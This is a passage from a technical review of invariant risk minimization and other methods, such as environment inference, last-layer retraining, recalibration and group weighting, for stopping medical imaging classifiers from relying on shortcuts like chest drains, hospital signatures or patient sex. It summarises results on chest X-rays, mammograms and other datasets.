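As the previous section explained, a network that recognises the source of each image incurs no IRM penalty on such data. If the two sources serve as the environments, the full IRM condition also rules out any representation that does not separate them. Every patient at one source has the disease and no patient at the other does, so no image from one source may have the same representation as an image from the other. A real sign of the disease meets this requirement only if every positive patient has it and no negative patient does.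 A network can meet the requirement much more easily by recognising the source.

Comparing patients with the same diagnosis doesn't help either. All the positive patients come from one source, so there are none elsewhere to compare them with, and every model satisfies the condition. Adding more sources that each have only one label doesn't solve the problem. If a developer makes two environments, each pairing a positive collection with a negative one, a network that recognises all four collections still predicts every label correctly in both. At least some sources have to supply both labels, as Henry Ford Health did for Zhang and colleagues.

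A combination of diagnosis and spurious feature can also be missing from a single dataset. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) describes a collection of skin images in which almost half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. However these images are divided into environments, none will contain a malignant lesion beside a patch, so someone would have to create or collect such images.

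### Hospitals, scanners and patient groups

Even if every site has both labels and the same disease prevalence, IRM can exclude a shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the disease varies between sites. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) calls this requirement *falsity exposure* and notes that an invariant predictor may still depend on a spurious correlation that is the same in every group.

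Suppose the drain agreed with the diagnosis in 90% of cases at both hospital A and hospital B. ERM would give the drain a weight of 2.20, and the resulting probabilities would be correct at both hospitals. The IRM penalty would be zero, so IRM would produce the same model as ERM whatever the penalty weight. At hospital C, this model would give patients with the lung sign a 25% probability of pneumothorax instead of 75%. Equal agreement across the training hospitals is quite plausible, since many hospitals treat pneumothorax in the same way.

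Dividing the images by whether they were taken before or after treatment would work better. No image taken before treatment shows a drain, so the absence of a drain predicts the diagnosis differently in each group. At the rates in the invented example, the lung sign would be the only useful representation that satisfies IRM's condition. Dividing the images this way requires records of when each patient was treated, and training data that includes untreated patients.

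Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from, so using hospitals as environments also raises the problem that Guo and colleagues studied. A network could give the drain its best weight at each hospital, 2.20 at A and 1.39 at B, without incurring a penalty. Guo and colleagues' distribution matching would prevent this.

Scanners within one hospital may make better environments in some respects, because their images usually have more consistent labels and prevalence may differ less between them. For example, pneumonia rates differed much less between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department than between Mount Sinai and the NIH. But the patients also receive similar treatment, so the link between drains and disease may hardly vary between scanners. Scanners seem most useful as environments when the strength of a shortcut differs between the departments that use them.

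Patient groups, such as men and women or different age bands, can serve as environments only if the shortcut's strength differs between them. Using sex as the environment does not alone stop a model from using sex, because if the representation identifies a patient's sex, none of its values occur in both groups and IRM cannot compare outcomes for the same value. The prevalence of many diseases also changes with age, so even a sign with the same sensitivity and specificity at every age would violate IRM's condition, because the probability of disease given that sign would differ between age bands.

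Hospital records may contain many other attributes, and Zheng and Makar propose a test for choosing among them. An attribute is relevant only if it is associated with the diagnosis after accounting for the other attributes, and visible in the image after accounting for both the other attributes and the diagnosis. For an eye disease caused by diabetes, camera quality and the patient's sex could both qualify, because both affect images of the retina. Sugar intake can lead to the disease but probably leaves no trace in the image beyond the signs of the disease itself.

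To test whether the attributes are visible in the images, Zheng and Makar train a model to predict them from half of the images and check its predictions on the other half. Narrowing the list helps because every diagnosis then has to occur with every combination of the relevant attributes only. Zheng and Makar use the selected attributes for weighting, not as IRM environments, which seems more direct when the shortcut itself is labelled.

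### Inferring environments from a trained model

If nobody recorded a useful attribute, a program can try to find environments in the training data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced the best-known method, EIIL. It trains an ordinary model, finds the division of the training data that gives this model the largest IRM penalty, and then trains a new model with the resulting groups as environments.

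If the ordinary model uses only the drain, the most revealing division puts the aligned cases, where the drain is always right, in one group and the misaligned cases, where it is always wrong, in the other. The lung sign is right in 75% of cases in both groups, so IRM keeps it. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments, although the margins of error overlap.

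The method fails if the ordinary model already uses the right feature. The division then makes the lung sign look unstable, and IRM discards it and keeps the drain. Creager and colleagues observed this failure on Colored MNIST when they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, so that shape predicted the label better than colour and ordinary training did well. They also show that no division violates IRM's condition more than dividing the cases by label, with one label in each group, though other divisions violate it equally. Dividing by label would recreate the problem of single-label sources.

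*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can reliably infer the right environments from images and labels alone. Its example uses the same rates as the invented hospitals. In the pooled data from A and B, the sign agrees with the diagnosis in 75% of cases and the drain in 85%. Two other hospitals could produce the same pooled data if the drain agreed in 85% of cases at both, while the sign agreed in 80% at one and 70% at the other. The drain would then be the stable feature. Nobody can tell the two pairs of hospitals apart without knowing which hospital each image came from.

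They confirmed this by building a version of Colored MNIST in which colour was stable and shape was not:

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL treated shape as the stable feature in both datasets. IRM identified the right feature each time because it had the environment labels. When the exact environments are unknown, Lin and colleagues propose using other information recorded with each case, such as its date or location. Their method uses this information to learn the division into environments that most increases the penalty. In a hospital, the date might reveal a change in treatment policy. The method cannot detect a shortcut whose strength is unrelated to anything on record.

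Le and colleagues built environments from clusters instead of the model's errors. They trained an ordinary network on Colored MNIST and divided its representations into eight clusters. Nearly all the images in each cluster had the same colour, so those with the cluster's less common label were mostly images whose colour was not the usual one for their label. These less common images formed one environment. The other contained the same images plus an equal number with the more common label.

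IRM then reached 68.0% on the test data. ERM reached 65.7% when trained on the second, balanced group alone, compared with 16.9% when trained on the original data, so most of the improvement came from balancing the data, not from IRM. The method also requires the shortcut to shape the clusters more than the disease does. The pathology encoder Hibou-L may meet this requirement, since the hospital outweighed the tissue in Grisi and colleagues' tests. With Virchow2, clusters would more often follow the tissue, and the exceptions within them might be unusual or mislabelled cases. Le and colleagues tested only Colored MNIST, so it is unknown whether the method works on medical images.

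## What happened when IRM was tested on medical images?

On images from hospitals not used in training, plain IRM did about as well as ordinary training (ERM) on chest X-rays, and worse on mammograms and microscope slides. The more favourable results come from experiments in which researchers knew the shortcut or had built it into the data. These experiments come closer to meeting IRM's assumptions because researchers can vary the shortcut's link to the disease between environments. But when the shortcut was the patient's sex, IRM did not beat ERM on chest X-rays, even though the link was deliberately varied.

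### Favourable results with known shortcuts

In 2022, two researchers who later took part in the mammography study described below used a method based on IRM to remove the influence of sex and age from models trained on NIH chest X-rays. They said the method captured the features responsible for disease instead of spurious correlations. Hospitals usually record sex and age, so developers can check directly whether a model still depends on them. Success with these two recorded attributes is little evidence of how well a model would perform on images from another hospital's scanners.

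*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a pneumonia test in which the hospital was the shortcut. The images came from the NIH and from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China, and the average pneumonia X-rays from the two places look different, for instance along the top edge. In one training environment, 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from the NIH, and in the other, 80% did. In the test data, only 10% did. Colour matched the label at the same rates in Colored MNIST.

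The paper's proposed method, DIRM, did significantly better than the alternatives. This supports the general idea of comparing environments, but the result is for DIRM, not IRM itself. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, also object that the training and test data overlap substantially. Both datasets include patients from both hospitals, in different proportions, so a model has already seen pneumonia in X-rays from Guangzhou before the test, whereas a model used at a new hospital would not have seen any cases from there.

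Zhang and colleagues mention one earlier test that used four chest X-ray collections as environments. In that test, IRM Games, the variant that trains a separate classifier for each environment, marginally improved pneumonia detection on out-of-distribution data.

### Chest X-rays from an unseen hospital

Zhang and colleagues then compared eight training methods, including ERM, IRM and V-REx. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, treating each collection as one environment, and tested on PadChest, the only one of their four collections from outside the United States. The model had to detect eight findings at once in one version of the experiment and only pneumonia in the other. The network was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet.

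The researchers took particular care in choosing settings, a step that had undermined the original results on Colored MNIST. For each method, they tried ten random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and kept the model with the highest AUROC on a separate set of images. They repeated this search five times. The separate images came either from the two hospitals that supplied the training images or from the NIH collection, which they had kept out of training for this purpose, but never from PadChest.

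The table gives the mean AUROC on PadChest and the standard deviation over the five searches. The last column is for an ordinary model trained on other PadChest images.

| Task | Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Trained on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight findings | Training hospitals | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.857 ± 0.019 | 0.846 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.006 |
| Eight findings | NIH | 0.845 ± 0.014 | 0.846 ± 0.011 | 0.844 ± 0.012 | 0.894 ± 0.006 |
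| Pneumonia | Training hospitals | 0.718 ± 0.053 | 0.711 ± 0.076 | 0.719 ± 0.029 | 0.841 ± 0.022 |
| Pneumonia | NIH | 0.697 ± 0.046 | 0.693 ± 0.029 | 0.712 ± 0.034 | 0.841 ± 0.022 |

The scores for IRM and ERM never differed by more than 0.01. For the eight findings, five searches are enough to rule out an advantage for IRM of more than about 0.02. For pneumonia, the scores varied so much between searches that a real difference of nearly 0.1 in either direction could have gone undetected. V-REx was slightly but fairly clearly worse than ERM on the eight findings when the settings were chosen using data from the training hospitals.

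The model trained on PadChest detected pneumonia much better than any model from the American hospitals, so there was room for improvement. But shortcuts may account for only part of this gap. A model trained on PadChest also learns that hospital's labelling habits, its mix of patients and perhaps its own shortcuts, such as the link between scanner and pneumothorax that Pedersen and colleagues found there. A method trained only on American data could not learn these things, however well it excluded spurious features.

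The datasets also violated IRM's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues used them unmodified in this part of the study, and pneumonia appeared in 7.4% of MIMIC-CXR images and 2.5% of CheXpert images. A sign with the same rates as the lung sign at the invented hospitals would therefore indicate a 19% probability of pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and 7% in CheXpert, so IRM would penalise a model for relying on it. There were also only two training environments.

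A tie with ERM can also mean that the IRM penalty was too small to have much effect, since choosing settings by performance at the training hospitals tends to favour small penalty weights. Zhang and colleagues examined this possibility with hospital records instead of images. In a task where the test hospitals turned out to resemble the training hospitals, the smallest penalty weights gave the best test results, and strong penalties made the results clearly worse. For the X-rays, the scores alone don't show how strongly the selected IRM models enforced invariance.

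Choosing the settings on NIH images did not help either. ERM scored 0.017 lower on the eight findings and 0.021 lower on pneumonia than when the settings were chosen on images from the training hospitals, although both differences could be noise. A hospital kept aside for choosing settings is useful only if it differs from the training hospitals in the same way as the hospital where the model will be used. The NIH collection may not be closer to a Spanish hospital than to two American ones.

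IRM has done worse on microscope slides. Zhang and colleagues cite WILDS, a benchmark of seven real-world datasets that includes the Camelyon17 slides. Koh and colleagues, who built it, tested IRM and a method that aligns the statistics of representations across hospitals. Both were more than 10% less accurate than ERM on Camelyon17, and neither beat ERM on any of the seven datasets. This is discouraging because hospital signatures are very strong in pathology, so a method that removed them would be especially valuable there.

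### Mammograms from Egypt and Sweden

Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025) tested IRM with more environments in *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*. They trained breast cancer detection models on five public collections, two from the United States, two from Portugal and one from Cyprus, treating each as one environment. They then tested the models on unseen data from Egypt and Sweden, and on held-out images from the two American collections, CBIS-DDSM and EMBED.

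They used two convolutional networks, ResNet34 and the newer ConvNeXt-tiny. Because a tumour may occupy only a small part of a mammogram, they first trained each network on small patches with and without lesions. They then trained it further on whole images, reduced to 576 by 448 pixels to save computing power.

The study has two ERM baselines. One is a standard, fully optimised ERM model. The other is a model trained by running the IRM code with the penalty weight set to zero, a common baseline in papers on invariant learning. The table gives the AUROC for each.

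| Network | Method | CBIS-DDSM | EMBED | Egypt (unseen) | Sweden (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Standard ERM | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | IRM code, zero penalty | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.669 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | IRM | 0.590 | 0.604 | 0.709 | 0.580 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | V-REx | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.596 |
| ResNet34 | Standard ERM | 0.785 | 0.524 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
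| ResNet34 | IRM code, zero penalty | 0.788 | 0.630 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
| ResNet34 | IRM | 0.460 | 0.391 | 0.436 | 0.495 |
| ResNet34 | V-REx | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.628 |

With ConvNeXt-tiny, IRM scored 0.123 below standard ERM in Egypt and 0.147 below it in Sweden. The second baseline, which set IRM's penalty to zero, scored 0.034 below standard ERM in Egypt and 0.058 below it in Sweden. Adding the penalty lowered the score by another 0.089 in each country. Between a quarter and two-fifths of IRM's deficit therefore comes from how the researchers trained the model, not from the principle of invariance.

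One possible reason is that the IRM code adds up the average loss of each collection, so all five count equally whatever their size. An image in a small collection therefore has more influence than an image in a large one, whereas ERM on pooled data weights all images equally. The standard model may also have benefited from more tuning. Either way, a study that compared IRM only with the IRM code with the penalty set to zero would have understated how well ordinary training can perform.

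IRM's results on the training collections indicate that it lost more than a shortcut on the mammograms. On Colored MNIST, IRM was less accurate than ERM in the training environments because it gave up a shortcut, but its test results were much better. On the mammograms, IRM did worse than ERM on every collection. With ResNet34, its AUROC was below 0.5 on both American collections, so the model ranked cases worse than chance even for images from sources it had trained on. A model that had only given up a shortcut should still be able to use real signs of cancer.

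Vo and colleagues attribute this to severe underfitting and conclude that the penalty is hard to optimise on large images. This fits the earlier observation that a strong penalty applied too early pushes a network towards giving every image the same score. But the study doesn't report the penalty weight, when the penalty took effect or how the researchers chose their settings. A weaker or later penalty might have avoided the collapse. The results are good evidence that IRM can fail badly even when competent researchers use it, but they don't reliably show how well it can work.

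Whether V-REx helped depends on the baseline. With ResNet34, it scored higher than the zero-penalty code on all four test sets, by as much as 0.079 in Sweden. With ConvNeXt-tiny, it scored higher than that code on the two American collections but lower on the two unseen ones. It scored lower than standard ERM on both unseen collections with both networks. The study reports a single score for each combination, without repeated runs. In the chest X-ray comparison, the standard deviation between searches was as high as 0.076 for IRM and 0.034 for V-REx on pneumonia. If mammography scores vary as much, several of the differences between V-REx and the zero-penalty code could be noise, but most of IRM's losses are too large to be noise.

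On the Swedish images, where cancer is rare, IRM had the highest accuracy of the four methods with both networks (98.9% for ConvNeXt-tiny and 99.0% for ResNet34) but the lowest AUROC. The ResNet34 model presumably classified almost every mammogram as healthy.

It is unclear whether ERM had learned a harmful shortcut. With ConvNeXt-tiny, ERM did better on the Egyptian images than on held-out images from either American collection. The Egyptian cases may have been easier, so this does not prove that ERM used only signs of cancer. But if no important shortcut changed between the training data and Egypt, even a perfect version of IRM would not have improved the results there. A model trained on other images from the Egyptian hospital, like the PadChest model in the chest X-ray study, would have shown how much improvement was possible.

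Vo and colleagues looked for shortcuts with class activation maps, a kind of saliency map. The maps for ERM models mostly highlighted lesions. Maps for both ERM and V-REx models sometimes highlighted healthy tissue or background marks, so the V-REx penalty did not reliably keep models from relying on features other than the disease. They made no maps for IRM because they compared only the two best-performing methods. Such maps can also miss a shortcut spread over the whole image.

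They conclude that developers should collect data from more countries instead of relying on invariance penalties. Their results support the advice about penalties better than the advice about data, because every model in the study trained on the same five collections. The experiment therefore compares training methods and doesn't measure what the variety of the data contributed. Measuring that would have required training an ERM model on only one or two of the collections.

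### A test on a frozen encoder

Researchers trained the whole network in all the image experiments so far whose training is described in detail. Training only a small head on a frozen encoder should be easier for IRM, because it avoids much of the difficult optimisation. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, although IRM is only one of 20 methods in a side experiment.

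The task was to classify people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, using a brain MRI scan and demographic, behavioural and genetic data. A shared encoder turned each of the four kinds of data into 16 numbers. The training environments were three age groups of 415 to 429 patients each. The test group was 217 patients from the oldest 15% within each diagnosis. The researchers selected each model by its loss on 218 other patients from the same age range as the training data, and repeated the training of the heads three times.

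The ordinary head trained on the pooled data had an average AUROC of 0.738 ± 0.004 across the three diagnoses. An "IRM-style" head scored 0.728 ± 0.010 and a V-REx head 0.736 ± 0.008. These methods used settings fixed in advance, so a better penalty weight might have changed the order. The standard deviations understate the uncertainty because all three repetitions used the same encoder and patients.

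This result is weak evidence about medical images in particular. A head that received only the MRI features scored 0.582, while one that received only the other information scored 0.734. The scan therefore added very little, so the test can't show whether IRM removes shortcuts from images. The age groups also may not have been suitable environments, because the experiment had no known shortcut whose strength differed between them.

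The heads were also more complex than the linear heads discussed earlier. If the IRM-style head used the standard design in this experiment, with two layers of 256 units, it had more than 80,000 weights for 1,264 training patients. It could have memorised their diagnoses, which would make the IRM penalty disappear whatever features the head used. Stopping training when the validation loss no longer improved would have limited memorisation, but it would also have given the penalty less time to take effect.

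Zhu and colleagues had trained the encoder on the same source patients' diagnoses instead of using a foundation model, so it may already have discarded information that was useless for that task and strengthened any shortcuts that helped. None of the tests described here applied IRM to the frozen features of a large pretrained medical encoder, such as RAD-DINO or UNI, so they don't show how IRM would perform in the setting where many hospitals are now likely to encounter shortcuts.

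The same paper includes V-REx in a larger comparison that used no images. The task was to predict deaths in intensive care, training on one American database and testing on another. V-REx scored 0.804, against 0.808 for a comparable ERM model. With the databases swapped, the scores were 0.778 and 0.783.

### Is it enough to know the shortcut?

The contrast between the staged tests and those on real hospital data suggests that IRM works when the shortcut is known and its strength varies. Zhang and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays by making the patient's sex a shortcut for pneumonia. They discarded images from each collection until the share of men and women with pneumonia matched the values in the table. The last column, calculated from these values, gives the AUROC of a program that ranks every man above every woman and ignores everything else.

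| Collection | Use | Men with pneumonia | Women with pneumonia | AUROC of sex alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Training | 20% | 2% | 0.78 |
| CheXpert | Training | 10% | 3% | 0.65 |
| NIH | Choosing settings | 7% | 4% | 0.57 |
| PadChest | Test | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

This looks like a good opportunity for IRM. Sex is a useful predictor in both training environments, its strength differs considerably between them, and it is useless in the test data. Chest X-ray networks can also detect sex easily, so ERM should be tempted to use it. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment once with the patient's sex as an additional input and once without. These are the AUROCs on PadChest:

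| Settings chosen on | Sex given to the model | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | No | 0.640 ± 0.032 | 0.605 ± 0.040 | 0.640 ± 0.029 |
| Training hospitals | Yes | 0.669 ± 0.043 | 0.639 ± 0.027 | 0.626 ± 0.044 |
| NIH | No | 0.624 ± 0.041 | 0.630 ± 0.013 | 0.682 ± 0.038 |
| NIH | Yes | 0.658 ± 0.025 | 0.621 ± 0.073 | 0.656 ± 0.033 |

IRM scored below ERM in three of the four comparisons and 0.006 above it in the other. The best evidence for invariance is V-REx's 0.058 advantage in the third row, but V-REx had no such advantage in the other rows, so this may well be chance. A model trained on similarly sampled PadChest images reached about 0.84. ERM's score of 0.640 was also well below the 0.718 it had reached on the unmodified collections. That drop is consistent with harm from the shortcut, though some of it may have come from having fewer images.

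Withholding the patient's sex did not clearly help on the X-rays either. ERM's average score was about 0.03 higher when the model received the patient's sex, although that difference is within the noise. On hospital records, where sex is harder to infer from the other inputs, ERM's AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.652 when the model received it. The model can probably infer sex from an X-ray even when it isn't given separately.

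Zhang and colleagues also compared how often the models detected disease in men and in women. A model that ignored sex should have been fairer and more accurate on the test data. Few methods had a significantly smaller gap in detection between the sexes than ERM, and those that did performed much worse overall.

IRM can therefore fail even when the shortcut is known and its strength varies between training environments. One likely reason is that pneumonia was more common in one training collection than the other. Resampling brought the rates closer together, but they still differed, at about 7% in MIMIC-CXR and 5% in CheXpert. The invented lung sign would indicate pneumonia with a probability of 19% in MIMIC-CXR and 14% in CheXpert, so IRM would still penalise it. Networks can also recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which lets them satisfy the penalty by treating each hospital differently.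 Finally, the models had only two training environments, as in Colored MNIST, but their images differed in far more than colour. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A simpler experiment with intensive care records did give IRM a modest advantage. The task was to use patients' first 48 hours of data to predict whether they would die in hospital. Zhang and colleagues added an artificial feature to each record, a copy of the outcome with some errors. The copy was correct for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, but only 10% in the test region. It was correct for half the patients in a separate group of hospitals that the researchers could use to choose settings.

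| Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training regions | 0.305 ± 0.048 | 0.347 ± 0.041 | 0.349 ± 0.067 |
| Separate hospitals | 0.678 ± 0.087 | 0.733 ± 0.016 | 0.612 ± 0.142 |

The data used to select settings made far more difference than the training method. Selecting settings on data from the separate hospitals raised ERM's AUROC by 0.37, while replacing ERM with IRM raised it by about 0.05. ERM scored 0.87 without the artificial feature, so IRM was far from removing the feature's influence. When the feature was less reliable (80%, 70% and 60% in the training regions), IRM scored 0.748 and ERM 0.697 with settings selected on the separate hospitals. When the feature was no better than chance on average across the training regions, the two methods performed equally.

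A developer can use this result without adopting IRM. If one hospital is known to have a weaker link between the shortcut and the disease, its images may be more useful for choosing between models than for training them. Such a hospital is hard to find when nobody knows what the shortcut is. In the chest X-ray test on unmodified data, holding out the NIH collection brought no such benefit.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why these methods handle artificial shortcuts more easily than real ones. An artificial shortcut is often a single feature with an extreme link to the outcome, so the model has only one feature to avoid. Researchers can also adjust the environments until they differ enough. In real data, nobody knows how many spurious features there are, so nobody knows how many hospitals IRM would need.

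IRM could not handle even an artificial shortcut when it was mixed with useful information. In another version of the intensive care experiment, Zhang and colleagues added noise that depended on the outcome to the patient's weight on admission, and reversed this link in the test region. With settings from the training regions, IRM's average AUROC was within 0.01 of ERM's in all four variants, and neither method scored above 0.56. With settings from the separate hospitals, IRM did worse than ERM in three of the four. This version is probably a closer guide to medical images than the one with a separate feature, because a scanner's noise or a patient's sex affects the same pixels that show the disease.

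## Can a shortcut be corrected without IRM, or without retraining the encoder?

Several methods can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut without IRM, and some of them leave the encoder unchanged. Nearly all of them need labels for the shortcut on at least some of the images, a requirement IRM was meant to remove. Correcting the head or its output can be enough when the encoder has learned signs of the disease but the head gives them too little weight, but no new head can recover signs that the encoder never learned.

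### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson made an early argument that a network's reliance on a shortcut arises in the head, its last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains the whole network in the ordinary way, freezes the encoder, and then retrains only the last layer on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. They found that this can restore robustness, so the ordinary network must have learned real features alongside the shortcut.

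At the invented hospitals A and B, 150 of the 2,000 patients have a pneumothorax without a drain, and another 150 have a drain without a pneumothorax. The largest balanced set therefore has 150 patients for each of the four combinations, or 600 in total. Drains are equally common among sick and healthy patients in this set, so the drain's weight in the retrained layer is zero, while the lung sign's weight stays at 1.10. Somebody has to record which of these 600 patients have a drain, but this is no longer necessary once the model is in use.

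### Correcting the model's output

Kina and Petersen leave even the last layer alone. They start from the observation that ordinary training adjusts a model's probabilities to the prevalence in each group it can recognise. In the pooled data from A and B, 85% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, against 15% of those without one. The model therefore begins with a high probability for anyone with a drain and a low one for everyone else. Their remedy is to replace each group's prevalence $\pi_g$ with one common value $\pi^*$. In log-odds, the corrected probability $r'$ is given by

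$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-\ln\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}+\ln\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*},$$

where $r$ is the model's original probability for a patient in group $g$. The formula removes the group's own starting point and puts the common one in its place. With $\pi^*=50\%$, it subtracts 1.73 for a patient with a drain and adds 1.73 for a patient without one. The ordinary model's score, $1.10\,s+1.73\,d$, becomes $1.10\,s$, and the drain drops out completely. At hospital C, patients with the lung sign now get a probability of 75% and those without it 25%, which are the correct figures.

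Changing $\pi^*$ moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so it changes the probabilities that doctors see but not how the model ranks patients. At a clinic where 10% of patients have a pneumothorax, the same formula with $\pi^*=10\%$ turns the 75% into 25%.

A real network's scores rarely follow the formula exactly, so Kina and Petersen fit one calibration curve to the validation images with drains and another to those without, weighting the images so that sick and healthy patients count equally. They tested this on CheXpert with 2,307 training images, in which 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the other patients. The 100 test images included 25 of each combination of drain and diagnosis. They fine-tuned all of one model, a DenseNet-121, and trained small heads on two frozen medical foundation models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP. Each cell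 below gives the AUROC on aligned cases and then on misaligned cases, averaged over ten runs.

| Correction | DenseNet-121, fine-tuned | MedImageInsight, frozen | MedSigLIP, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 / 0.226 | 0.898 / 0.642 | 0.893 / 0.568 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 0.806 / 0.452 | 0.747 / 0.689 | 0.731 / 0.630 |
| Recalibration by drain group | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.730 / 0.893 | 0.757 / 0.874 |

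Without a correction, the DenseNet usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. Recalibration raised its AUROC by 0.5 on misaligned cases and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on aligned cases. Much of the lost performance did not reflect diagnostic skill, since a program that only detected drains would score 1 on the aligned cases.

Kina and Petersen conclude that the head is the main bottleneck. Because the correction used only the model's final score and the patient's drain status, the result shows that the disease information had not disappeared, but it doesn't show that the encoder was undamaged. After the same correction, the frozen encoders averaged about 0.81 over aligned and misaligned cases, well above the DenseNet's 0.73. Perhaps fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut left the DenseNet able to detect fewer signs of disease, although the three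 encoders also differ in their pretraining.

DFR did worse than recalibration with all three encoders, which Kina and Petersen take as a sign that retraining the last layer is unnecessary. The small dataset may have put DFR at a disadvantage, because a balanced set drawn from their 577 validation images would contain fewer than 300, and the last layer can easily overfit to so few.

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

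A calibration curve normally rises throughout, so recalibration doesn't change the order of two patients in the same drain group. The large gains in the table come entirely from changes in how patients with drains rank against patients without them. In a clinic that sees only untreated patients, recalibration would leave the AUROC unchanged. It could still prevent the failure at hospital C, where the ordinary model put every patient below the threshold.

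The method also requires the drain status of every new patient. Kina and Petersen obtained most of their CheXpert drain labels from a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, and kept only the images on which it was most confident. A hospital would need labels for the doubtful images too, and a wrong label can make the prediction worse than no correction would. A patient at hospital A or B with a drain but no lung sign gets a probability of 65% from the ordinary model and 25% after a proper correction. If the drain is missed, the program adds 1.73 instead of subtracting it, and the probability rises to 91%.

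Each AUROC was computed on 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, so a score of 0.73 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.14. The DenseNet improved by far more than that on misaligned cases, but smaller differences between methods could be noise. On the frozen encoders, the recalibrated heads did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones. The correction may have gone too far, so that a drain now lowered the score for pneumothorax. Or the collapsed lungs without drains may have been easier to see, since a drain lets the lung expand again.

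For hospitals that can't supply drain labels at the time of prediction, Kina and Petersen offer a training penalty, conditional score matching:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSM}}=\tfrac12\,\sigma_G\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid G,Y=1]\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma_G\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid G,Y=0]\big).$$

Here $R$ is the predicted probability, $G$ the drain group, $Y$ the diagnosis and $\sigma_G$ the standard deviation across drain groups. Among the invented patients with a pneumothorax, the ordinary model gives an average probability of 87% to those with a drain and 27% to those without, so its penalty is large. A model that uses only the lung sign gives both groups an average of 62.5%, so its penalty is zero. The penalty imposes a weaker version of the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived for tasks in which the disease causes the image, because it equalises only the averages.

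The IRM penalty can be used to train a head on a frozen encoder. With a version that averages over the whole training set, the MedImageInsight head scored 0.773 on aligned cases and 0.890 on misaligned cases, slightly better than recalibration. The MedSigLIP head scored 0.681 and 0.857, slightly worse than recalibration. Recalibrating these heads afterwards lowered their combined scores, and Kina and Petersen can't yet explain why.

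They also tested a DenseNet on SIIM-ACR, a larger dataset with 8,460 training images. Without correction, its misaligned AUROC was 0.496. Recalibration again gave the best overall result, ahead of a method by Saab and colleagues that trains the model to base its prediction on the diseased region. That method needs someone to outline the region in the training images.

### Weighting and contrastive training on a frozen encoder

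A developer can also train the head differently from the start. The simplest way is to weight each image by the inverse of its group's size, where a group is one combination of diagnosis and shortcut. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a more elaborate method on frozen BiomedCLIP features. Its chest X-ray task was to detect pneumothorax in CheXpert, with any visible medical device as the shortcut. Within each diagnosis, about 98% of the training images were in one group and 2% in the other, so weighting makes an image from the smaller group count about 49 times as much as one from the larger group.

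A program can label tens of thousands of images as having or not having devices after an expert labels a few by hand. It averages the encoder's output for the expert's images with devices and for those without, then gives every other image the label of whichever average its own output is closer to. This works only if devices strongly affect the encoder's output, which is also what makes the shortcut easy to learn.

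SpurCon itself trains a small network between the encoder and the final classifier with a *contrastive* loss, which pulls the representations of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. For each image $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_i,z_p\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(\langle z_i,z_a\rangle/\tau)}.$$

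Here $\langle z_i,z_p\rangle$ is the similarity of two representations, $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar pairs, and the sum over $a$ covers the other images in the batch. All images in the three sets $P_k(i)$ share the diagnosis of image $i$. The weight is $\alpha_1=4$ for images of the same patient with a different device status, 2 for images of the same patient with the same device status, and 1 for images of other patients. The loss therefore puts the most weight on matching the representations of two X-rays of one patient's pneumothorax, taken before and after doctors inserted a drain.

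On the X-rays, an ordinary head was 35.6% accurate on its worst group. Weighting alone raised this to 71.0%, and SpurCon, which combines the weights with a contrastive part, raised it to 73.0%. The AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.888 with weighting and 0.889 with SpurCon. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from weighting, which takes one extra line of code once the groups are known. The contrastive part contributed more on the Waterbirds photographs, where worst-group accuracy rose from 58.1% to 79.4% with weighting and 87.1% with SpurCon.

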